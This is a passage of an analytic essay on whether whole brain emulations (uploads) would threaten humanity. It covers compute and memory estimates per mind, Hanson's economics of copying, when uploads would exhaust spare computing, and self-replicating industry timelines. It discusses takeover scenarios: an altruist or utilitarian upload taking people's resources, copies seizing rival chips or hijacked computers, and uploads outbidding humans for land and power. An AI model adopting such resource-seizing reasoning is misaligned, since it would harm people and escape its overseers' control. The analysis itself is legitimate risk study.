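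*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes the idea that having been human would make an upload safer than an AI. It argues that engineers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing the model. Even a perfect copy of a good person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike any humans have experienced. Drugs can change someone's personality, and making her vastly more intelligent could change it much more. The effects would probably be harder to interpret than in a machine whose architecture the engineers control. The memo also predicts that human-level AI will arrive years before the first human upload, so the upload would exist alongside more capable machines and would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone.

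*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* takes a position between these. It argues that a faithful upload would mostly share human values and, given the danger from AI, would probably be worth the risk. But research would produce partial copies of the brain's workings long before it produced a person, and AI developers could use those to build more powerful machines with no human attachments. Dearnaley is more pessimistic about the uploads themselves, and considers uploading more dangerous than AI. He would allow enhanced uploads only under a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload, but anyone who could build that AI would have much less need for a trustworthy upload.

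These writers disagree partly because they compare different things. An accurate copy of a kind person looks safer than an AI whose goals nobody knows how to set, but a slightly faulty copy, upgraded many times by trial and error, looks worse than an AI that engineers have studied closely for years. Provided the engineers' studies work, the second comparison seems closer to the case Stross described, since the first uploads would probably be faulty and an uploaded superintelligence would by definition be heavily upgraded.

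### Altruists with better uses for the land

Even if the superintelligence remained a genuine altruist, it might take resources from people who have not been uploaded and give them to someone who would benefit more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify because they could be cheap to run, experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or feel longer and deeper pleasures than any human. Their designers could even give them desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist.

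In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could instead sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, ought to give such minds everything and let humanity perish once people are no longer useful.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would owe to digital minds, but an uploaded altruist could reason in the same way. It would value people, so *v* would be well above zero. But *g* would now include everything that other minds could do with people's resources. If a month of one person's life adds 1 to *v*, the digital minds that could use the same resources add 120 to *g*. This argument has the same structure as Leitl's, with welfare in place of diversity.

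Many moral views block this conclusion. Someone who believes in property rights may think it wrong to take people's land however much good it would do elsewhere. Someone who thinks we have no duty to create new people, however happy they would be, can refuse to create super-beneficiaries, though that doesn't settle what to do once they exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles also cause trouble. If every mind is entitled to the same basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, each share falls below what a human needs to live. If every mind has a vote, digital minds soon control taxes and property law, and people could then starve without anyone breaking a rule.

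An upload would probably not begin as a strict utilitarian, since most people would save a brother before 120 strangers. That favouritism would leave most of humanity exposed, but it would protect the people she cared about. The danger here comes from an unusually impartial upload. Feygin and colleagues want to select for universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people, and their ideal candidate might be more likely than a selfish one to conclude that she should replace us.

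Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would get nearly everything she wanted. Humans might find the result at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would be enormous. Both sides could accept the split as insurance against losing outright, or because they were unsure which moral theory was true. An altruist who had no such doubts and faced people with no bargaining power would have less reason to give up even the 0.01%.

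The compromise also has to last once humans are outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying, such as quotas, or a bond that parents must post to cover their offspring's needs. Someone who copies herself might also have to share her vote with the copies, a rule Dearnaley favours too. Shulman and Bostrom's main suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to maintain the compromise.

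They ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to consent in this way, and reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. That is a fair answer for a mind built from scratch. But an upload already has a particular person's preferences, and rewriting them so that she agrees to the terms would be much closer to brainwashing.

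## How much computing an uploaded mind needs, and how much exists

Some uploads might spare people out of affection, but Stross relied on his expectation that there would be enough computers for everybody. Whether he was right depends on how much computing one mind needs. He took his figure from Moravec, who worked it out by starting with the eye.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eyeball. It belongs to the brain, but it does a job that engineers already know how to program. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, and mostly signals edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

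100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. In an earlier version of the calculation, in *After Life*, Moravec (1989) started from the same billion instructions, chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, and arrived at 10¹³. Scaling by neurons alone would have given 10¹², and scaling by volume alone 10¹⁴. The estimate can therefore change a hundredfold depending on which measure is used, even if the rest of the brain works much as the retina does.

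Differences in units add some further uncertainty. Moravec counted instructions, while most later writers count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, warns that there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. A rough conversion he takes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation turns Moravec's 10¹⁴ into 10¹¹, while counting one instruction as one operation leaves it at 10¹⁴.

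Even that was a great deal of computing in 1999. The most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few trillion instructions per second, so one mind would have needed dozens of them. Stross's claim that there would be more than enough computronium to go round was a forecast about future computers. It has held up well so far, at least on Moravec's figure. By 2020 a single chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations per second.

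### Matching a brain and copying one

Moravec asked how powerful a computer would have to be to behave as capably as a person. Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 per second. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

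It isn't clear that an upload could use such programs. It is supposed to be a copy of a particular woman, and her memories may depend on small differences between individual synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do the same sums as a mechanical adding machine with very little computation, but a program that reproduced one particular adding machine, including the worn gear that sticks on sevens, would have to keep track of the gears.

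Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make this distinction using a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate her style very well, but if it were asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably invent something. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the best-known recent estimate of how many operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform. Carlsmith expressly left out whether the resulting system would be the same person as anybody. The most common method he reviewed counts the pulses that pass through synapses. If each of 10¹¹ neurons has 10⁴ connections and fires once per second, 10¹⁵ pulses pass through synapses every second, and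 the simplest version of the method allows one operation for each. Carlsmith found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. He also stressed that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

The computing needed to run a copy of a brain depends on how much detail the copy must include. The simplest common model of a spiking neuron treats it as a leaky container that fills with electric charge, fires when the charge reaches a threshold, and then resets. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating one neuron this way takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, which is 4 to 40 times what Moravec allowed. A model that includes the channels through which sodium and potassium enter and leave the cell takes from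 a few hundred to well over a thousand. Running this more detailed model for 100 billion neurons would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, not counting synapses. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computing that researchers can usually follow them for only billionths of a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which Carlsmith summarises, estimates how much computing a brain emulation would need at several levels of detail. The estimates are 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model of the activity of whole populations of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cells' metabolism, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most people expected the necessary level to lie between the spiking network and the metabolic model, or from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵.

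These figures are very rough. Carlsmith suspects that the workshop's attendees were unrepresentative, and he notes that the 10¹⁸ figure doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the list, which would give about 10¹⁹. Still, the low end of the range is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. Stross had borrowed a figure for matching a human mind and applied it to a mind that would begin as a copy of a human mind.

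The two figures might converge later. Once engineers had a working upload, they could simplify it a little at a time and check whether the uploaded person noticed. In other fields, better software has sometimes greatly reduced the computing a task needs. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000. A 43,000-fold reduction would bring the requirement for a mind from 10¹⁸ to below Moravec's 10¹⁴. But nobody knows whether a brain does that much unnecessary computation, and the first upload would have to run before anyone had removed it.

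### Hidden computation inside neurons

In his post, Stross also asked readers to suppose that microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that form part of a neuron's skeleton, did much of the brain's computing and stored its long-term memories. Scientists who measured only the signals coming out of each neuron would then miss most of the computation. He thought the brain's computational complexity could be "ten or twelve orders of magnitude" higher as a result, which would raise Moravec's estimate from 10¹⁴ to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

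There is a physical argument against a correction this large. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most about 10²² irreversible operations per second, according to a calculation by Sandberg that Carlsmith reports. Stross's corrected figures are a hundred to ten thousand times higher than that limit. Even a published estimate that counts computation in the microtubules is only 10²¹, seven orders of magnitude above Moravec's, and it assumes that microtubules compute at all.

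Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. They also limit only how much computing the brain does, and simulating something can take far more computing than the thing itself performs. For example, a program that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would overwhelm any computer on Earth, even though the water solves no problems. If some memory depended on the exact state of the molecules in a neuron, copying the person might take as much computing as Stross feared, even though her brain performed far fewer than 10²⁴ operations per second.

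Most of the evidence on memory points to the synapses instead. Neuroscientists generally think that lasting changes in synapse strength underlie learning. In one study of mouse cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, which gives some hope of reading memories from images of a brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues also say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful copy needs. Their candidates include particular proteins, chemical messengers that spread through the tissue, and the glial cells that surround neurons. The physicist Adrian Kent also says in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that we don't know whether a description in terms of neurons and synapses is enough to explain how the brain functions.

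Researchers have enough computing power to simulate the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but they don't know exactly what to simulate. The worm has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could devote more than three trillion of them to each neuron, which is billions of times Moravec's allowance. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations.

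### What researchers have emulated so far

Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulated worms with simulated bodies now reproduce some basic behaviours. Researchers have also mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. This took 33 person-years of checking the computer's tracings by hand. Models built on such maps correctly predict how particular circuits respond when a fly feeds or grooms.

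Mammals are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording activity in a living brain is harder still. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the most anyone has recorded in mice is about 1%. Some teams have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain to test hardware, but with simplified neurons.

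Mapping a whole mouse brain would be a large industrial project. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that the images would cost $200–300 million and human checking another $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Newer software may make checking cost about as much as imaging, according to the 2025 report. The raw images of a human brain would fill more than two billion one-terabyte disks. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

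This timing supports Stross's argument. If computers become powerful enough to run a person decades before anyone can scan one, the first upload will arrive in a world that already has a great many computers. But their owners will be using them, so an upload will have to rent, buy or steal them.

### Chips per mind

Suppose the world's data centres hold ten million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times as fast as the chip that cost $10,000 in 2020. The true number of chips changes constantly, but tripling it would only triple the number of minds they could run, while estimates of the computing one mind needs differ by factors of thousands or more. If each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, together they draw ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

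| Estimate | Operations per second | Chips per mind | Power per mind | Minds on ten million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 100 watts | 100 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough to match a brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 kilowatt | 10 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10,000 |
| Sandberg's limit from the brain's energy use | 10²² | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | 1 |
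| Moravec with Stross's correction | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 1 billion to 100 billion | 1,000 to 100,000 gigawatts | None at full speed |

Stross's first premise, that one uploaded mind needs little of the computing available, holds even if Moravec's figure is 10,000 times too low, because one mind would still need only a ten-thousandth of the chips. The premise fails at around 10²², where a single mind would need every chip in the world. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* reports that one of the more pessimistic estimates puts the brain at 10²¹, and that the person who made it thought this placed the brain's algorithms out of reach for the century. A million chips of the assumed kind, a tenth of the stock, would supply that much computing.

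An uploaded mind also needs memory, which may matter more than the number of operations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A single modern chip is therefore fast enough to simulate a whole mouse brain. But the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory and a chip has at most 288 gigabytes, so storing it would take four to seven chips.

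By the same arithmetic, if each human neuron needs no more computing and memory than a mouse's, a brain with 86 billion of them would need about 26 to 344 chips to do the calculations, but 4,500 to 9,000 to hold the data. Ten million chips would then have room for only one or two thousand people. Engineers could add cheaper memory outside the chips, though moving data to and from it would slow the mind down. The links between chips are reportedly the other main bottleneck for simulating a mammal's brain.

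An upload that was short of memory might find it easier to think faster than to copy itself, provided the links between its chips could keep up. Each copy needs its own memory because it starts to have its own experiences, while running one mind faster needs hardly any more memory. The thousands of chips that hold one mind would already have at least thirteen times the arithmetic capacity it needs at ordinary speed.

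### Cheap minds and costly minds

If a mind needs as little computing as Moravec thought, the first upload occupies a tenth of a chip and doesn't need to take anybody's land to get another chip. But she can also copy herself immediately. Sotala imagines a mind that hijacks as many personal computers as the most successful criminal hackers have, each a hundred times as powerful as in 2012. If the mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, it can run 12,000 copies of itself on that network. If it needs 10¹⁸, the same network can run only one copy, at about an eighth of the speed of an ordinary person.

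Cheap minds can speed up too, though adding chips helps less than one might expect. Some steps in a calculation have to wait for earlier ones. If a fraction *f* of the work can be shared among *n* processors, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 99% of a computation is split among 1,000 processors, it runs about 91 times faster than on one, and adding more processors can never make it more than 100 times faster. The brain does much of its work in parallel, so the parallel fraction *f* may be very close to 1 for an upload, but the links between chips would still limit the speedup.

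If running a mind takes a great deal of computing, computing is scarce from the first day. An upload that needed 10²² operations per second could run at full speed only if everyone else switched off their AI programs. She would have good reason to want more chips but would be in no position to seize them. Stross himself wrote that a mistake about the brain's complexity would lower a superintelligence's advantage over us to the same degree. At 10²⁴, all ten million chips together would run one person at a hundredth of normal speed, and a thought that normally takes five seconds would take more than eight minutes. At 10²⁶ it would take nearly fourteen hours, so the owners of the chips would have plenty of time to decide whether to shut her down.

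In the decision rule, *g* is low if uploaded minds need little computing, because abundance makes other people's resources hardly worth taking. If they need a lot, *c* is high because an attack would probably fail. Both protections are weaker in between. If each mind needed 10¹⁸ operations per second, a company that owned 1% of the chips could run a hundred copies of its best engineer day and night. The copies could get a lot done but would still be short of computers. They would want the other 99% of the chips first, so their earliest victims would probably be rival companies, well before anybody's farm was worth taking.

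## How quickly uploads would use up the spare computing

A company that ran a hundred copies of its best engineer would probably want a hundred more. Stross's second premise is that such demand for computing outgrows the spare supply slowly, because superintelligences need time to develop themselves.

### Faster, more numerous or bigger

Adding to a mind is probably the slowest way to use more computing, since somebody has to know what to add. With that knowledge, a single mind could use a great deal. Billy Brown (1999), in *Re: Uploaded memories*, suggested that one upload might handle a single job or thousands, depending on its internal architecture and its hardware. Memories also take up storage, which Anders Sandberg wrote in the same discussion would always be scarce because it is so easy to fill. He wrote that turning the Moon into storage was "just the start".

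An upload can run faster without anyone understanding how it works. Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, supposed that an uploaded brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than a person. Two years later he described an upload with a body seven millimetres tall, which would move and think about 260 times faster than we do and use 16 watts. But he didn't expect early uploads to pay for much extra speed, since most of their colleagues would be human and most of the processes they managed would run at a human pace. He expected demand for speed to grow later, when communities of uploads could agree to live faster.

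Copying is easier still. The day before Stross's post, Bradbury asked what a lone upload would do if it had monopolised the computronium and could run more than 10⁵⁰ instructions a year. He thought boredom would drive it to upload everyone who was willing. Hanson replied that it could make copies of itself for company. If that wasn't enough, it could upload a thousand people and have the company of perhaps billions of copies of each. On Moravec's figure, a billion copies each of a thousand people would need 10²⁶ operations per second. That is a tiny fraction of what Bradbury's upload would have, but ten thousand times what ten million modern chips could supply.

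Uploads can also be copied quickly. By the memory estimate based on mouse neurons, a whole person would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabytes per second could send that file in four to seven hours. If every new copy could be sent on at the same rate, copies of one upload could fill the memory of ten million chips in two or three days, while a chip factory takes years to build. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, put the potential doubling time of an upload population at "days or less", since a copy is an adult from the start.

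But each copy has to run on somebody's machine, and the owner will want to be paid, so the spare computers will fill up this quickly only if someone has a reason to pay for the copies.

### Why copying would pay

Hanson gave a reason in 1994, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her husband and her paintings, while the copy will start with nothing. Hanson thought the lawyer might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which was possible if the copy's wages covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are high enough, the copy can buy her own hardware with a loan and repay it from her earnings.

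Suppose an upload's computers, electricity and loan repayments come to $20,000 a year, and contract lawyers earn $150,000. The first copy makes a profit of $130,000 a year, and the second makes almost as much. Each new copy lowers the wage slightly, but copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $20,000.

Hanson argues that wages would fall even if most uploads refused to copy themselves. A few willing uploads would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Wages for contract lawyers, for example, would fall to about the lowest that any willing uploaded lawyer would accept, and copies of that lawyer would make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. The same would happen in trades that no upload had learned, because a copy could borrow to pay for training. Janitors would be safe from this competition for longer than programmers, since early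 uploads would lack good bodies.

Selection then pushes wages down further. Lenders prefer candidates who are capable and content with very little, because they are most likely to repay. Hanson expected that most uploads would soon be people who valued life even when it was hard or short. But he didn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because a family of copies that spent everything on more copies would eventually fall behind one that also invested. Uploads would give up only the comforts that didn't make them more productive.

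Hanson's account is a problem for Stross, because in it surplus computing makes copying attractive. Cheap computers make an upload cheap to run, and whenever a copy can earn more than the rent on a computer, somebody has a reason to run one there. This would happen even if no upload became any more intelligent.

Hanson nevertheless thought it could leave almost everyone better off. Biological people would lose most of their wages, but a vastly larger workforce would produce much more, and land, buildings and company shares would rise in value. A person with a typical mix of these assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working "yet get richer and richer". This would work only if uploads repaid their loans, the law let people spread their investments, and people did so in time. Hanson advised his readers to buy mutual funds and real estate. To help those who would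 otherwise lose out, he preferred a tax on uploads and copies to a ban. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

### Room for everyone

Nine days after Stross's post, Kathryn Riley raised the same question on the list, asking whether there would be enough storage for uploads' memories. Hanson replied that the number of people who uploaded mattered less than the number of copies each would make. At some point the price of storage would deter some copy from keeping one more memory. In a more extreme case, an upload who had rented the hardware it ran on with credit would fall behind on the payments and face eviction from that hardware.

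Sandberg was less worried. He wrote that the solar system had space for huge populations of uploads, and that resources would probably not become a problem for much longer than centuries or millennia unless people started copying themselves "as crazy".

This interested the writer Damien Broderick, because Hanson had once told him that his book *The Spike* contradicted itself. As Broderick recalled, the book claimed that machines able to assemble almost anything would encourage a utopia in which people gave things away, but it also took seriously Hanson's forecasts about uploads, which would put "savage pressure on resources". Broderick said he tended to side with Sandberg. Hanson answered that Sandberg had been careful to say "if". Hanson thought it very unlikely that people with cheap, fast copying would stop copying before the typical copy lived near subsistence.

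Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, quoted this answer and drew a conclusion that matters for Stross's window. If uploads multiply soon after the technology appears, the early adopters will "gobble up most of the available computing resources". Broderick wondered whether uploads would remain separate people, since they might rewrite themselves or link up with other uploads and with AIs. But linked minds need computers too, so this might change who uses the machines without leaving many more of them idle.

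Sandberg made a better objection, that most of the work of settling the solar system would be routine, so uploads would have little reason to copy themselves endlessly to do it. Hanson wasn't sure he had understood, but took this to mean that future economies would have less demand for intelligent labour, which he thought unlikely. How quickly uploads would use up the spare computing depends heavily on who is right, because nobody will lend money to a copy that has no work to do.

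Sandberg and Hanson agreed that individuals would grow richer only if their numbers grew more slowly than the economy. Hanson pointed out that for many thousands of years economies doubled about every 900 years. Populations could grow faster than that, so most people lived near subsistence. In the last few centuries economies had doubled about every 15 years, faster than people can raise and train children, and incomes rose. He expected uploads to reverse this by multiplying faster than the economy, even if it doubled every year.

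### When demand meets supply

The same comparison gives a date for the shortage. Let *D* be the computing that uploads want at the start and *S* the computing available to them. If demand grows at a steady rate *d* and supply at a steady rate *s*, then after *t* years demand is *D*e<sup>*dt*</sup> and supply is *S*e<sup>*st*</sup>. The two are equal when

*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / (*d* − *s*)

Something that doubles every *T* years has a growth rate of 0.693/*T*. Suppose supply starts at a million times demand, demand doubles every month and supply doubles every year. Then ln(*S*/*D*) is 13.8, demand's growth rate *d* is 8.32 and supply's growth rate *s* is 0.69, so the surplus lasts 13.8/(8.32 − 0.69), or about 1.8 years. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since a million is about twenty doublings and demand gains eleven doublings a year on supply.

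| Starting supply divided by demand | Demand doubles every | Supply doubles every | Surplus lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | month | year | 1.8 years |
| 1 thousand | month | year | 11 months |
| 1 billion | month | year | 2.7 years |
| 1 million | month | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 million | month | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1 million | day | year | 20 days |
| 1 million | week | year | 4.7 months |
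| 1 million | 6 months | year | 20 years |
| 1 million | year | year | for ever |

If demand doubles every month, making the starting surplus a thousand times larger adds only eleven months, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. The dispute over how much computing a mind needs therefore matters somewhat less. If Moravec's estimate is 10,000 times too low, the shortage arrives about 1.2 years earlier at the same growth rates. Slowing demand to one doubling every six months makes the surplus last eleven times as long.

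Supply matters more if it can grow nearly as fast as demand. In a 2006 email debate with Hanson about uploads, the bioethicist James Hughes recalled a talk in which Hanson had forecast an economy that doubled every couple of weeks. If the supply of computers grew that fast, demand that doubled every month would never catch up, but demand that doubled every day would still do so in about three weeks.

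Nobody knows how fast demand would grow. The time it takes to copy a file suggests days, but Hanson gave reasons to expect a slower pace. Every job is a little different, and people learn most of what they need by watching and working with colleagues. An upload can read all the law books quickly, but if it takes six months to learn how a particular firm and its clients behave, a lender may want to see how the first few copies do before paying for a thousand more. For the surplus in the first row to last ten years, demand would have to double no faster than about every four months. Growth that slow is conceivable, but Stross gave no reason to expect it.

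The formula also assumes that uploads could always pay for computing. But the rent on computers would rise as the surplus shrank, and fewer copies would be worth making, so *t* is roughly when computing becomes expensive. In the very long run, supply cannot keep growing at a steady percentage rate. Bostrom pointed out that even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, roughly as a power of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

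### What might slow demand down

Hanson's lawyers copy themselves because others will take the work if they don't. A superintelligence with no competitors doesn't face that pressure. It might even avoid making copies, since a copy that changed its mind about something important would be the kind of rival den Otter worried about. Hanson told the list that someone who limited her copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth" and leave a few very rich descendants with plenty of memory. But a lone superintelligence could still use a lot of computing by enlarging itself.

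Restraint is less effective when there are many uploads, because only one has to keep copying itself for the population to grow quickly. If 999 uploads out of a thousand never copy themselves, and the remaining one and its copies double in number every month, they outnumber all the others after ten months.

A law could restrain everybody. Hughes wanted strong regulation to slow the transition, and a guaranteed basic income for those it left behind. Hanson replied that uploads' wages could stay far above the cost of making them only if somebody prevented the vast majority of uploads from existing, through population controls far more draconian than China's.

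A looser limit might be enough to preserve the surplus of computers, since that is easier than keeping wages high. If each upload could make one copy a year and none could run any faster, demand would double every year, which never causes a shortage in the table's last row. But the limit would be hard to enforce. If 1% of uploads ignored the law and doubled every month, their demand alone would exhaust the supply only about seven months later than with no law.

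Uploads might also move to a country that allowed copying, or hide their copies with cryptography, as Hanson expected some to do. Bostrom argued that if competition did favour such growth, the only remedy might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Hanson also warned against delaying uploading, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads would then start with faster and cheaper hardware, and the transition would be more sudden. A delay would therefore enlarge the starting surplus of computing, which would add little time before uploads used it up, but it might also make their demand double faster, which would shorten that time considerably.

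Uploads might run out of good uses for more computing. The thousandth engineer on a project adds less than the tenth, and an investor who has thought about a purchase for a subjective year may gain little from a second year. Even a slight slowdown in the growth of demand would make the surplus last much longer. If each doubling of demand in the first row of the table takes 5% longer than the one before, the surplus lasts 3.6 years instead of 1.8. If each doubling takes 10% longer, demand never rises above about an eighth of supply.

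Diminishing returns seem to restrain competitors less than they would a single mind. Two companies that design rival chips may each buy more computers merely because the other has, even when the extra designs are hardly better. A superintelligence working alone can stop when the next improvement isn't worth the effort.

### From expensive computers to expensive food

People who haven't uploaded need few processors, so a rise in the price of computing would not by itself kill them. It would threaten them if someone could profit by using the farmland and electricity they depend on to build and run more computers.

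Electricity supplies would probably be strained early. If uploads filling ten million chips doubled in number ten more times, with no gain in efficiency, they would draw about ten thousand gigawatts, roughly half of humanity's current use of all forms of energy. Uploads would pay high prices for power because they cannot think without it, and households would have to match those prices.

Uploads could then start to compete with people for land. Suppose a hectare of farmland can either feed five people or hold solar panels that produce an average of 100 kilowatts. If an upload needs one kilowatt, the hectare can support a hundred uploads. If each upload can spare $100 a year for land, together they can offer $10,000 a year in rent. To match that and keep the land for food, the five people would each have to pay $2,000 a year, and by this time most of them may have lost their jobs to uploads.

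Uploads could harm people who have not been uploaded without wishing to, or even knowing about them. In the same way, well-paid newcomers to a small town can raise the rent beyond what the old tenants can afford. Those tenants can usually move somewhere cheaper, but moving would be harder if uploads were bidding for land everywhere.

A farmer who owns the field benefits, as Hanson predicted, because she can lease it for $10,000 and buy food elsewhere, but a tenant farmer gets nothing and loses his living. Hughes doubted that owning shares would protect most people. He said he owned mutual funds and still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future. Hanson replied that he knew his picture was scary, but that he was trying to make it realistic, not attractive.

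In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins of a society of uploads who work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. Scientific American's review of the book, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, summarised the forecast more bleakly, with some biological people living on their investments and everyone else dying out. The reviewer thought even this was too optimistic, because such clever uploads should find a way to take the investors' income too, and biological people would then go extinct unless uploads gave them welfare. The review doesn't explain how uploads would take the income, and whether they would respect human property is a separate question. But people who own nothing could starve even if every upload obeyed the law.

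People who have not been uploaded would probably have some warning. An upload might copy itself overnight, but covering the world's farmland with solar panels would take longer, and the price of computing would rise well before the price of food.

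## How long it takes to turn matter into computers

Machines that build other machines could make enough solar panels to cover the world's farmland much sooner than human industry would. Members of the Extropians list disagreed greatly about how much sooner. Bradbury (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, expected humanity to have "at least a thousand years" to adapt gradually to superintelligence. Corbin (2002) replied the same day that in some likely scenarios people wouldn't have a thousand minutes (about 17 hours). In the same thread, Leitl (2002) defended his view that a superintelligence could transform the Earth's surface in a few days. They were discussing AI, but the same physical limits would apply to an upload.

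Bradbury had once expected things to go faster. In August 1999, he called the molecular assembler, a machine that would build things atom by atom, including copies of itself, "the hard step" (*AI Researchers*, Bradbury 1999). He thought that once somebody had one, computing capacity could rise from nothing to 10²⁵ times that of a human brain in "a few weeks to a few months". He estimated about the same capacity for a complete Matrioshka brain.

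These estimates don't measure the same thing. Bradbury's short estimate starts once the assembler works. His long one includes the time needed to lift material out of the planets' gravity and move it around the solar system. Leitl also assumed working machines, but his estimate covers only the surface. Corbin accepted that a superintelligence would have little use for the Earth's iron core, and asked why that should save the surface. It is a good question, because people live on the surface and sparing the core would do little to protect them.

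### Machines that make machines

An ordinary car factory makes roughly the same number of cars every year. But if a factory can build a copy of itself, and each copy can do the same, the number of factories keeps doubling. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, while the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 19 trillion times as much. If power use doubled along with the number of factories, it would take about 44 doublings to go from humanity's current use to the Sun's entire output.

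An industry that doubles every year would use the Sun's whole output after 44 years, and one that doubles every month would get there in under four. If the 44 doublings took Bradbury's thousand years, the industry would double every 23 years or so, growing about 3% a year, much like a human economy. To meet his estimate of weeks to months, it would have to double every three days or faster.

Some bacteria copy themselves faster than that. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) notes that the fastest double in 15 to 20 minutes. But they can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. They show that fast self-copying is possible, but they don't show that a machine could copy itself that fast while making computers out of rock.

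*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow with today's methods if robots and AI replaced all human workers. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, then adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He estimates that the fastest-growing mix of industries would double in size about once a year if all its output went into building more of itself.

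The robots add little to the doubling time, because a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year repays its cost in about six weeks. If the owners spend part of the output on themselves, doubling takes about two years. An actual economy would also need several years to shift production from consumer goods to machinery.

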